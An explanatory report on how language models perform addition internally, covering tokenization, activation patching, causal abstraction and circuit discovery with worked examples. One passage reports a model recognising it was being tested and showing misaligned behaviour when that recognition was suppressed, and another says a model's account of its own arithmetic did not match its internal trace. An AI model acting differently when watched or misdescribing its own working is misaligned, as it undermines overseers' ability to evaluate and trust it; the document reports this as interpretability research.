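# How Much Detail a Mechanistic Account of Arithmetic in Language Models Needs

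## How a language model answers a sum, and the levels at which this can be described

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given "36 + 59 =", a competent model continues with 95, although no programmer wrote an addition routine into it. The network acquired this ability while learning to predict text. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain such abilities by working out which internal computations turn the input into the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish a strict technical sense of "mechanistic", in which an explanation must identify causes among the network's internal states, from a looser sense that covers any description of a model's internals.

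Addition has become a favourite test case because the problems are small, the answers are easy to check, and it is not obvious what method a network uses. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that a network could have learnt a known algorithm, developed its own or memorised a great many sums. Published explanations range from naming the layers responsible to giving equations for single neurons. A rough explanation can be compatible with a detailed one, because it can be a true simplification of it. But the detailed one usually takes far more work, so anyone who makes or judges a claim about a model's arithmetic has to decide how much detail the claim needs.

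### Tokens

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives these instead of characters. Different models split numbers differently. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has one token for each whole number from 0 to 999, so "36 + 59 =" becomes four tokens: 36, +, 59 and =. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports that the single-token range ends at 361 for GPT-J and 557 for Pythia-6.9B, two older open models. Google's Gemma-2-9B splits every number into digits, so it receives 36 and 59 as the separate tokens 3, 6, 5 and 9.

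The way a model splits numbers into tokens changes the task of adding 36 and 59. In Llama 3, the answer 95 is one token, which the model produces in a single step. But the token for 36 doesn't show the digits 3 and 6, so the model must have learned in training whatever it uses about tens and units. Gemma receives each digit as a separate token but has to combine them, and it produces its answer from left to right, with the 9 before the 5. Since 3 + 5 is only 8, the model must already have accounted for the carry from 6 + 9 when it produces the 9.

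Kantamneni and Tegmark expect models that make each digit a token to need additional algorithms for collating digits. Nikankin and colleagues studied only models that pack several digits into a token, and they warn that their analysis might give different results for single-digit tokens. Gemma uses single-digit tokens, so a finding about GPT-J or Llama needs to be tested on Gemma before anyone extends it to that model.

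### From tokens to an answer

The network that processes the tokens is a transformer, in the variant that *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. It first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in GPT-J). From then on each position in the prompt has its own running vector, the residual stream, and the layers revise it one after another by adding to it. For position $i$ and layer $l$, Kantamneni and Tegmark write

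$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l$$

where $h$ is the running vector, $a$ is what the layer's attention adds, and $m$ is what its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. The parts of the network have no other line to one another: *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between layers and positions.

Attention moves information from one position to another. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, 16 in each of GPT-J's 28 layers. At the "=" position, a head compares the running vector there with the vectors at every position so far and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to mix the vectors, applies a linear transformation, and adds the result to the running vector at "=". A head that puts nearly all its weight on 59 in effect copies something about 59 to the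 "=" position. Heads can't use later positions, so the position of 36 never receives anything about 59. The "=" position, where the answer has to appear, can receive information about both numbers only through attention heads.

An MLP layer works on one position at a time and transforms what is there. It multiplies the running vector by a matrix, which yields a longer list of numbers (16,384 per layer in GPT-J), and puts each of them through a simple non-linear function. The resulting values are the neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, and the layer adds these vectors up in proportion to the neurons' values:

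$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u(x)\, w_u$$

To explain a neuron, one must therefore explain both which inputs $x$ make its value $n_u$ large and the vector $w_u$ that it writes. Llama 3 computes the values with an extra gate, but the sum has the same form. Researchers commonly treat an attention head or a whole MLP layer as one component.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at "=" into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns the logits into probabilities. If 95 has the highest logit, it is the model's most likely answer. Each component adds its output to the vector, so the logit of 95 is, apart from a normalisation step, a sum of contributions from each component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) calls the measurement of these contributions direct logit attribution.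 This method misses a component's indirect effects through later components. For example, a head that copies 59 to the "=" in layer 10 may add nothing directly to the logit of 95 and still be necessary, because without it the later MLP layers would have only one of the two numbers.

The architecture does not determine how the network adds, and the method need not resemble the one taught in school. Anthropic's researchers traced this sum in their own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and published the result in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their series of interpretability reports. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5, and the two together gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That does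 not match the trace, so a model's own explanation is a poor substitute for examining its internal computation.

### Patching, ablation and probes

Researchers learn what a component does mainly by interfering with it. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation (any intermediate vector or value) with the corresponding one from a different prompt and measure how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026), which explains the technique to non-experts, breaks it into three runs of the model. For a sum, the first run might process "21 + 17 =" and store its activations. The second would record the normal answer to "36 + 59 =", and the third would repeat the second with one stored activation substituted. If substituting a late MLP layer's output makes 95 less likely and 38 more likely, that output carried information that distinguishes the two sums.

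Nikankin and colleagues turn this into a score. With $r$ the original answer, $r'$ the answer to the other prompt, and $P$ and $P^*$ the probabilities before and after patching, the effect is

$$E(r,r') = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r')-P(r')}{P(r')} + \frac{P(r)-P^*(r)}{P^*(r)}\right]$$

averaged over many prompts. Both terms are relative changes, and this has consequences. If 38 starts at one in a million and patching lifts it to one in a thousand, the first term comes to about 1,000, even though the model still answers 95. A score in logits or in plain probability would rank the same components differently in some cases. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and method could indeed lead to different interpretations, so two studies that disagree about a component may only have measured it differently.

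The direction of the swap determines what the experiment tests. Kantamneni and Tegmark run the model on an altered sum and restore one activation from the original, which tests whether that activation is enough to bring back the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues instead disturb an activation in the original run, which tests whether the model needs it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for this technique.

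A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* takes it to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, but Ferrando and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate for a disturbance, which can make a component that normally matters seem unimportant.

Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many prompts. Suppose a researcher replaces one head's output at "=" with its average over several hundred sums. The average still fits an arithmetic prompt but contains nothing specific to 36 or 59, so if the model still answers 95, it did not need that head for this sum. Setting the activation to zero would be simpler, but Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros can push the network into states it never enters in normal use, and a wrong answer is then weak evidence that the head matters. Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, which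 is the subset of a model's parts, and sometimes of the connections between them, thought to carry out a task. They usually ablate everything outside the circuit and measure the share of the full model's task score that remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from an activation, for instance the answer 95 from the vector at "=", without interfering with the model's computation. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position of Llama3-8B, with 1,000 possible answers. The probes recovered the correct answer with high accuracy only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of the model's 32 onwards.

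Such a result shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Saphra and Wiegreffe count this lack of causal grounding among the standing criticisms of probes. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) gives an example from an arithmetic circuit. Applying the model's final matrix directly to the output of one late attention head ranked the right answer first in 22% of cases, the best result of any late head, yet removing the head left accuracy at 100%.

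### Four levels of description

With these tools researchers have produced accounts of addition at four levels.

| Level | What it describes | A statement about "36 + 59 =" |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Which heads and MLP layers matter, and what information passes between them | A few heads copy information about 36 and 59 to the "=" position, where later MLP layers raise the logit of 95. |
| Representation | How activations encode numbers, and how the network transforms the encodings | The vectors for 36 and 59 place each number on several circles and a line, and the network builds the same kind of encoding for 95. |
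| Neuron | What single MLP neurons respond to and what they write | One neuron responds to sums between, say, 90 and 100 and favours those answers; many others respond to other simple patterns, and together they favour 95. |
| Weight | How the behaviour follows from the model's learned parameters | Given these weight matrices, the logit of 95 must exceed every other, and the derivation shows why. |

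Numbers repeat at regular intervals around the circles in the second row. On a circle with period 10, for example, 36, 46 and 56 all fall on the same point because they share a last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe their account as the first representation-level explanation of a mathematical capability in a large language model.

The weight level is the most demanding. A weight-level account has to show why the weights produce the result, preferably for a whole class of sums at once. Multiplying out the weights is not enough, since running the model does that too and explains nothing. Kantamneni and Tegmark present evidence that certain MLP layers build the encoding of the sum from the encodings of the two numbers, but acknowledge that they do not know the exact mechanism. Activation patching may not reveal it either. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes activation patching, which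 locates where information takes effect during a run, from intervening on the parameters, which can point to the information's source.

One account is coarser than another if it groups together some internal states that the other distinguishes. For example, an account that tracks only the last digit of the sum does not distinguish 85 from 95. Coarseness is not a fault in itself. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the theory of causal abstraction, under which a simplified causal model can be faithful to the full one and still count as a mechanistic explanation.

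### Two things that "detail" can mean

An account can be detailed because it names small parts or because it describes much of what those parts compute. Ferrando and colleagues divide the field's methods in much the same way, into those that locate the parts responsible for a prediction and those that decode the information those parts hold.

A detailed list of the parts a model uses may not explain how it adds. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J still completed 80% of their addition prompts when they kept 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and mean-ablated the rest. A list of those neurons is about as detailed as a list of parts can be, but it doesn't show whether the model adds by looking up stored answers, by carrying digits or by some other method. They could start to explain the addition only when they fitted an equation to each neuron's input, in terms of the two numbers and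 their sum. Nikankin and colleagues had likewise identified 3,200 important neurons per arithmetic operation before they could say what any of them responded to.

An account can also divide a network into large parts and still describe them precisely. The circles-and-line encoding treats the whole running vector at one position, 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, as a single part. But it describes that vector with nine functions of the number it encodes, from which one can work out which sums the network should represent similarly. Someone who asks for "more detail" about a circuit could therefore want smaller parts or a more precise description of what each part represents, and these require different experiments.

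### Which models and which answers

Nikankin and colleagues studied open models of between 6 and 70 billion parameters, and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three from the lower end of that range. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested their models on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and measured accuracies of 80.5% for GPT-J, 77.2% for Pythia-6.9B and 98.0% for Llama3.1-8B. Their patching experiments and Nikankin and colleagues' circuit search used only prompts that the model answered correctly. The findings therefore mainly explain how the models get sums right, and explaining their errors needs separate evidence.

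Other studies train small transformers only on arithmetic, often on modular addition, where the result wraps round at a fixed number as hours do on a clock. *Assign and Add* (2026) traced the modular addition in one such network to its second layer and used probes to show that this layer's MLP was critical. Nikankin and colleagues doubt whether findings from such networks extend to large general-purpose models.

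In all these experiments the model answers in one step, without writing out any working. The leading systems of 2026 do far harder mathematics, usually with long written reasoning or with tools such as a program that does the calculation. The accounts of one-step addition do not describe written reasoning, in which each intermediate result becomes text that the network takes in again and a calculation can stretch over thousands of steps. Outsiders also could not simply repeat the experiments on the best-known systems, because patching requires access to a model's activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed even the architectures of GPT-4 and GPT-5.

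## Deciding how much detail a claim needs

How much detail an account needs depends on the claim it has to support. An account that tracks only the last digit of a sum is detailed enough to support the claim that the model can distinguish odd sums from even ones, but not the claim that it can distinguish sums above 90 from the rest, because the account treats 85 and 95 as the same. A coarse account is sufficient if, for every question relevant to the claim, the answer is the same within a stated tolerance for all the states the account merges.

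To write this in symbols, let $s$ and $s'$ be two internal states that occur on the inputs the claim covers, and let $c(s)$ be the coarse description of $s$. Let $q$ be any intervention the claim covers, including leaving the network alone, and let $m_q(s)$ be the output that a researcher then measures. The account suffices if

$$c(s)=c(s') \;\Rightarrow\; |m_q(s)-m_q(s')|\le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } q$$

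where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. A claim about average accuracy is easier to support, because the differences only have to stay below $\varepsilon$ after averaging over the inputs.

The criterion is based on what the philosopher of science James Woodward calls conditional irrelevance. Fine-grained variables are conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if changing them makes no difference to it once the values of the coarse variables are fixed. For example, once the temperature and volume of a gas are fixed, its pressure doesn't depend on which molecule moves at which speed. The tolerance relaxes Woodward's condition because two states of a neural network rarely lead to exactly the same output.

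### Causal abstraction and the interchange intervention

The theory of causal abstraction lets researchers test whether a simplification is true. In this theory, a causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one. A network and an algorithm are both causal models, so researchers can test whether the algorithm is a simplification of the network.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, worked with a small example. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, until it perfectly added three numbers $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ between 1 and 10. One hypothesis about its method is that it first computes an intermediate result $P = X + Y$ and then outputs $P + Z$. For this algorithm to be an exact simplification of the network, the following must hold for every input $b$ and every intervention $i$:

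$$\tau\big(\mathcal{M}_i(b)\big) = \mathcal{M}^*_{\omega(i)}\big(\delta(b)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the network, $\mathcal{M}^*$ is the algorithm, and $\delta$, $\tau$ and $\omega$ translate the network's inputs, states and interventions into the algorithm's. Intervening in the network and then translating the outcome should give the same result as translating first and then intervening in the algorithm.

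There are too many possible interventions to try them all, so Geiger and colleagues proposed a manageable kind, the interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have on another input. For example, the base input could be 2 + 3 + 4 and the source input 5 + 1 + 7. In the algorithm, $P$ is 5 + 1 = 6 on the source, and putting that value into the base calculation gives 6 + 4 = 10. The researcher then patches the activations thought to hold $P$ from the source run into the base run, and the hypothesis passes if the network outputs 10.

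This sets a stricter standard than ordinary activation patching, because the output has to change to the particular number that the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which this happens:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,s)\in\mathcal{D}} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{network}_{P\leftarrow s}(b) = \text{algorithm}_{P\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

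The same experiment can test the sufficiency criterion directly. $P$ is 5 in both 2 + 3 + 4 and 1 + 4 + 7, so the algorithm treats the two states as the same. Swapping the corresponding activations should leave the answer to the first sum at 9. If the answer changes, the network was using a distinction that the account omits.

A variable such as $P$ seldom has neurons to itself, so researchers usually look for it in a combination of many. A method called distributed alignment search learns a matrix $R$ with $k$ perpendicular columns of length 1, which picks out $k$ directions in the activation vector. The intervention then replaces only the part of the base vector $h_b$ that lies along those directions:

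$$h' = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s - h_b)$$

Training adjusts $R$ to make the patched network agree with the algorithm as often as possible. Because this search uses the hypothesis to find evidence for it, a high score must be interpreted carefully.

### What a high score can hide

Pîslar and colleagues tested the hypothesis that GPT-2 small holds the complete sum $X+Y+Z$ in one place, and it reached 100% accuracy at every layer, even the first few. Tests of other hypotheses showed that up to layer 4 the network still held the three numbers separately and had added nothing. These findings are compatible because a set of directions that carries all three numbers also determines their sum, so swapping it swaps the answer, whether or not the addition has happened yet. A high score for the first hypothesis at some layer therefore doesn't show that the network has computed the sum by then.

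The problem gets worse if the search may use any function instead of a matrix. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm there is a function that aligns the two perfectly. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. Suppose the vector at "=" is different for each of 10,000 sums. A flexible enough function can then recognise which sum a vector came from and supply whatever intermediate value the algorithm needs, and its inverse can turn an altered value back into a vector that yields the desired answer. The function is then doing the addition itself, so we can't learn from the score how the network adds.

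Their experiments support this. With non-linear functions, untrained language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a task that requires picking the right person's name to complete a sentence. Neither these models nor the smallest trained models they examined can do the task, yet both could be aligned with an algorithm that solves it. But as training continued, simpler functions were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the function is informative.

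Allowing only linear functions avoids the triviality, but it assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's work on number encodings among the evidence that networks do not always do this. Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to trade a function's complexity against its accuracy, so anyone who reports such a score should say which functions the search allowed. A sensible control is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores nearly as well, the original score is not evidence that the trained network uses the algorithm.

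A middling score is also ambiguous because a network that is in different states for different inputs might score the same as one that has half-finished the addition on every input. Between layers 4 and 11 of GPT-2 small, no hypothesis about a partial sum was fully accurate. The best was that the network had added $X$ and $Y$ but not yet $Z$, probably because the position of $Y$ can receive information about $X$ but not about $Z$. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network is in different states for different inputs at the same layer. The partial scores alone do not establish this, but the researchers also have better evidence. They combined several causal models, with the input determining which one applies, and the combination accounted for more inputs than a single model did at every level of accuracy.

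Geiger and colleagues faced the problem earlier, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), on the task of judging how two sentences relate logically. They treated 1,000 examples as points and joined two if interchange interventions between them succeeded in both directions. The algorithm held without exception on the largest group in which every point was joined to every other.

An account of addition that scores 80% might describe four fifths of the sums perfectly and the rest not at all, in which case it wouldn't support a claim about the remaining fifth. So a coarse account may need refining by dividing the inputs into groups, without dividing the network into smaller parts.

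### Whether more detail is always better

In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), the philosophers Carl Craver and David Kaplan argue that adding relevant details improves an explanation. They reject the view, which critics attribute to defenders of mechanistic explanation, that every added detail improves it. They judge relevance against a contrast, asking why one thing happened rather than another. "Why 95 rather than 85?" is a question about how the model gets the rough size of the sum, while "why 95 rather than 94?" is about the last digit. A detail can matter to one of these questions and be irrelevant to the other. The sufficiency criterion uses the same standard of relevance, but it allows a researcher to leave out relevant details whose effect is smaller than the tolerance.

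In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that researchers usually choose their level of detail arbitrarily, for instance because earlier studies worked at the same level. They accept that an explanation can be complete while ignoring details at other levels, but they object to explanations that locate a part without specifying how it operates, because these can create a false sense of understanding. In their example from research on factual recall, researchers had identified middle MLP layers as carrying factual information, but that did not make those layers the right place to change a fact. Predicting the effect of an edit required a more detailed account than locating the information did.

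Vilas and colleagues use an example from neuroscience to warn against starting at the most detailed level. Projects to map the brain's connections as finely as possible explained much less about cognition than promised, partly because neural parts rarely correspond one-to-one to cognitive operations. They recommend using work at each level to guide the search at the others.

Some claims require an account to get the intermediate steps right. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation and a model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate states also match, layer by layer. A pocket calculator is behaviourally faithful to any model that adds correctly, so it could be used to predict the model's answers to those sums, but not to support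 a claim about the model's algorithm.

A second paper by the same two authors, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), asks how to choose between explanations that compete. They recall a case in which two research groups explained the same network on the same algorithmic task, each apparently validly, with mechanisms that contradict each other. One of their measures makes added detail pay for itself:

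$$hv(E) = \log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

An explanation $E$ can be scored by its accuracy, $\text{Acc}(E)$, with a penalty for its complexity, $k(E)$. Accuracy here is the probability of the observed data if $E$ is true. An explanation is called hard to vary if every small modification lowers its score. The penalty discourages needless detail, because a detail that adds more complexity than accuracy lowers the score. But the score is calculated over all the data together, and a rare kind of sum contributes little to the total. An account that is too coarse for a claim about exactly those sums can therefore score higher than a more detailed one.

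### Full reverse engineering or enough for the use

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explained why the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to reverse engineer networks completely. The team now chooses a concrete task as a proxy for its real aim, tries the simplest method first, and turns to more elaborate ones only when that fails.

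Their main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests but had become better at recognising that it was being tested. Researchers at Anthropic extracted a direction associated with this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of roughly 8%. The method worked even though they understood very little of what was happening inside the model.

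The team's account of its own mistakes is just as relevant to arithmetic. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking activations down into more interpretable features, and judged progress largely by how accurately the features reproduced the activations. But nobody knew how small the error had to be for any particular purpose, so the team was measuring error without a stated tolerance.

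In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values, which reveals little per experiment and can give a misleading overall picture. A proper debugger exposes several false assumptions at once. He also argues that someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, which matters because future systems will probably differ greatly from present ones.

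As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. In 2022, a behaviour of roughly the same complexity took more than two dozen whole attention heads. Gao concedes that the two results are not quite comparable, because his group trained new models to be interpretable instead of explaining existing ones. He also acknowledges that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strongest available tests.

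Each position drew a serious objection. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* called full understanding unattainable. Even a perfect answer to a narrow question needs an argument that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it, so it still requires detail about the rest of the network. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have named the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory in advance, and that demanding a use steers people away from such discoveries.

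That last objection is about how to choose research, and it may well be right. For someone judging a single claim about a model's arithmetic, the pragmatic side has the better case, if only because no full account of a large model exists to compare with. But Gao's point about fixes that stop working still applies. Claiming that an account will still predict accuracy on two-digit sums in the next version of the model covers more states and needs more detail than claiming that it predicts the current model's accuracy.

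### The procedure

A coarse account of a network with billions of parameters treats many different states as the same, too many for anyone to compare them all. A researcher can instead propose finer accounts, each a guess about what the coarse one leaves out, and check whether the differences between the accounts would matter.

1. Write the claim as a set of inputs, a set of interventions, an output measure and a tolerance.
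2. Describe two finer accounts that both fit the coarse one.
3. Look for inputs or interventions covered by the claim on which the two accounts differ by more than the tolerance.
4. If there are any, test the model on them.
5. Add to the coarse account the one distinction that the test showed to matter, and start again. If the accounts do not differ anywhere in the claim's range, stop.

Most disputes can be narrowed at the first step, by stating the claim precisely. "The model can add two-digit numbers" leaves open which prompts count and how many mistakes are acceptable. A usable version would be that, without interventions, the model correctly answers 95% of prompts of the form "36 + 59 =", within one percentage point, where both numbers are between 10 and 99. A claim about the model's algorithm must also cover how the model behaves under interventions, because different algorithms can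 give identical answers.

Thinking of rival accounts is harder. They should differ from each other as much as the coarse account permits, because two near-copies will agree almost everywhere and their agreement is little evidence that the claim needs no more detail. Even if two very different accounts agree on everything the claim covers, a third that the researcher hasn't thought of might disagree, so a decision to stop is provisional. Only a proof from the weights rules out every alternative, and such proofs take a lot of work.

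### A worked example: rough size and last digit

Anthropic's trace of 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a good coarse account to test this on. The researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLP layers, using features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how these features influence one another. On the path for rough size, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. On the other path, features for the final digits feed one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.

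The intermediate features look like an unnecessary detour, but the architecture requires something of the kind. Before its non-linear step, a feature adds up separate contributions from the two numbers. If $f(x,y)$ is that total for the sum $x+y$, then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. A feature is active when its total is positive. One that responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also have to respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. No feature can recognise "the sum is 5" in a single step from the separate numbers. This rules out one finer account before any experiment.

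The trace does not show how the model combines a rough size with a last digit. One simple rule would be to take the numbers with the right last digit and choose the one nearest to the size estimate. This report, not Anthropic, calculated the implications of that rule. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so the rule gives the correct sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If the estimate is off by more than 5 but less than 15, the answer is wrong by exactly 10. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the rule gives 95. An estimate of 89.5 is nearer to 85, so the rule gives 85.

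Now suppose that the estimate's error is random and follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The share of wrong answers is the chance of an error larger than 5:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = 2\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sigma}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 2.5$ this comes to about 4.6%. The result depends heavily on $\sigma$: at 2 it is 1.2%, and at 4 it is 21%.

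Another finer account fits the same coarse description. Suppose the size path has no random error, but adds the exact first number to the second number rounded to the nearest ten. For 36 + 59, it estimates 36 + 60 = 96, and the model answers correctly. The estimate is off by less than 5 unless the second number ends in 5. For 36 + 55, the estimate is again 96, which is halfway between 91 and 101. If the model picks each equally often, it gets half of the sums like this wrong, which is 5% of all sums.

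| Question | Random error, $\sigma = 2.5$ | Second number rounded |
|---|---|---|
| How many sums of two numbers from 10 to 99 are wrong? | 4.6% | 5% |
| By how much are the wrong answers off? | Almost always 10 | Always 10 |
| How many are wrong when the second number ends in 5? | 4.6% | 50% |
| Is 36 + 55 harder than 55 + 36? | No | Yes |

Suppose the claim is that the model gets 95% of such sums right, give or take one percentage point. The two accounts differ by 0.4 points, which is within that margin, so the procedure stops there and the coarse account is detailed enough. It is also detailed enough for a claim about the typical size of an error, which one could compare with a model's recorded mistakes. But someone who wants to use the model on prices that often end in 5 is making a different claim, and the coarse account is useless for that claim until somebody tests the account. Twenty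 sums whose second number ends in 5 would be enough for the test, because one account predicts about 19 correct answers and the other about 10.

The last-digit path can also be described in more detail, for instance as a lookup table of digit pairs or as a rotation on circles. Both give 5 as the last digit of 6 + 9, so a claim only about correct answers doesn't depend on which description is right.

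Anthropic's researchers also ran interventions that bear on the nearest-number rule. When they reversed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path collapsed, but the feature for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. They note that the tens digit survived and that 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had added the second number's last digit to itself. But if the estimate was 92 and the last digit was 8, the nearest-number rule predicts 88, which is closer to 92 than 98 is.

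The researchers' fuller description includes a third path, of medium precision, between the rough estimate and the last digit. The obvious refinement is to separate this medium estimate from the rough one, because a sharper estimate could have kept the tens digit at 9. That would still not explain why the model answered 91 when they reversed the features for the final 9 instead, since adding 6 to itself would suggest 92. They caution against reading much into the exact digits. Reversing features also puts the network in a state it may never enter on its own, and the largest substitute they trained for this model still reproduced its activations with an error of about 22%. A wrong prediction might therefore come from the experiment rather than the rule, and swapping in the last digit from another real sum would be a fairer test.

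## Finding the components that do the arithmetic, and testing the result

Circuit discovery is the search for the attention heads and MLP layers that a model needs for a task. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers. Each acts at every position in the prompt, so a four-token prompt such as "36 + 59 =" has 4,224 places to patch.

### The first traces of arithmetic

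Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, made the search manageable by patching either a layer's whole attention output or its whole MLP output, at one position at a time. Their main model was GPT-J, and they posed the problems in words ("How much is 36 plus 59?") after two solved examples. They used six wordings for each operator and 50 pairs of prompts for each wording.

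The first MLP layer had a large effect at the positions of the two numbers. At the last position, attention had its largest effects in layers 11 to 18, and the MLPs had theirs around layer 20. This suggested that attention brings the numbers to the last position, where the MLPs use them to compute the answer.

But an MLP layer that merely passed on the second number would also have a large effect. To tell the two roles apart, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of sums that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Swapping information about the numbers should still disturb the model. Swapping information about the result should change nothing, because the result is 32 both times. They then calculated how much of the total MLP effect came from the later half of the layers at the last position:

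$$\text{RI} = \frac{\sum_{m \in \text{late}} \log(E_m+1)}{\sum_{m \in \text{all}} \log(E_m+1)}$$

Here $E_m$ is the patching effect of one MLP at one position, measured with the score that Nikankin and colleagues later adopted. When both sums have the same answer, the score simplifies to $\frac{1}{2}(x + 1/x) - 1$, where $x$ is the answer's probability after the swap divided by its probability before. The score is zero if the swap leaves the probability unchanged.

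In GPT-J, the late MLPs' share fell from 40.2% when the answers differed to 4.4% when they were the same. In three other models, it fell from between 33.5% and 43.2% to between 5.8% and 7.5%. The attention layers with the largest effects stayed much the same. This is good evidence for the proposed division of labour, because the late MLPs could easily have kept their effect if they had only been relaying the numbers.

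The late MLPs mattered much less in other tasks. Their share was 8.7% when GPT-J only had to retrieve a number stated in the prompt, and 4.2% when it had to recall a fact. Layer 19 still had the largest effect among the late MLPs in every task. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the 4,096 numbers in that layer's MLP output by their effect and compared the top 400 across tasks. Sums in digits and sums in number words shared 50% of the top 400. Sums and number retrieval shared 22 or 23%, and sums and factual recall shared 9 or 10%, about what chance would produce.

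Layer 19 therefore matters for arithmetic, but it does not serve arithmetic alone. To support the claim that some part of the model does, an account must divide the layer into smaller components.

### Searching for individual heads

The same researchers listed the treatment of each layer's attention as a single block among their study's limitations. Nikankin and colleagues removed it by patching every head separately. Their search in Llama3-8B can serve as a template:

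1. Choose prompts. They used 100 per operator for the search and another 100 for the test, with no solved examples in front, and kept only prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Pair each prompt with a counterfactual prompt that has a different answer, for example "226 − 68 =" with "21 + 17 =".
3. Patch one component at one position, measure the effect on both answers' probabilities, and average over the prompts.
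4. Rank the components by their average effect and keep the top ones.
5. Mean-ablate everything else and score what remains. Repeat with more or fewer heads to find the smallest set that still scores well.

The counterfactual prompt determines which components patching can find. In the example above, the two prompts differ in both the operator and the numbers, so patching can reveal heads that carry information about the operator. If both prompts had been additions, those heads would have seemed unimportant.

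Patching components one at a time can also miss heads that do the same job. Suppose two heads both copy 59 to the "=" position. Patching one of them may change little, because the other still copies 59, so both could rank low and be left out of the circuit. The ablation in step 5 would reveal the mistake, because the circuit would score low without the second number, but the researcher couldn't tell from that score which heads to put back.

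In Llama3-8B, MLP layers had larger effects than attention heads, and very few heads mattered. Six heads were enough for addition, with a faithfulness of 0.97, and six were also enough for subtraction and for division. Multiplication needed 20 heads and reached only 0.90. However, these circuits keep every MLP layer and leave out only attention heads.

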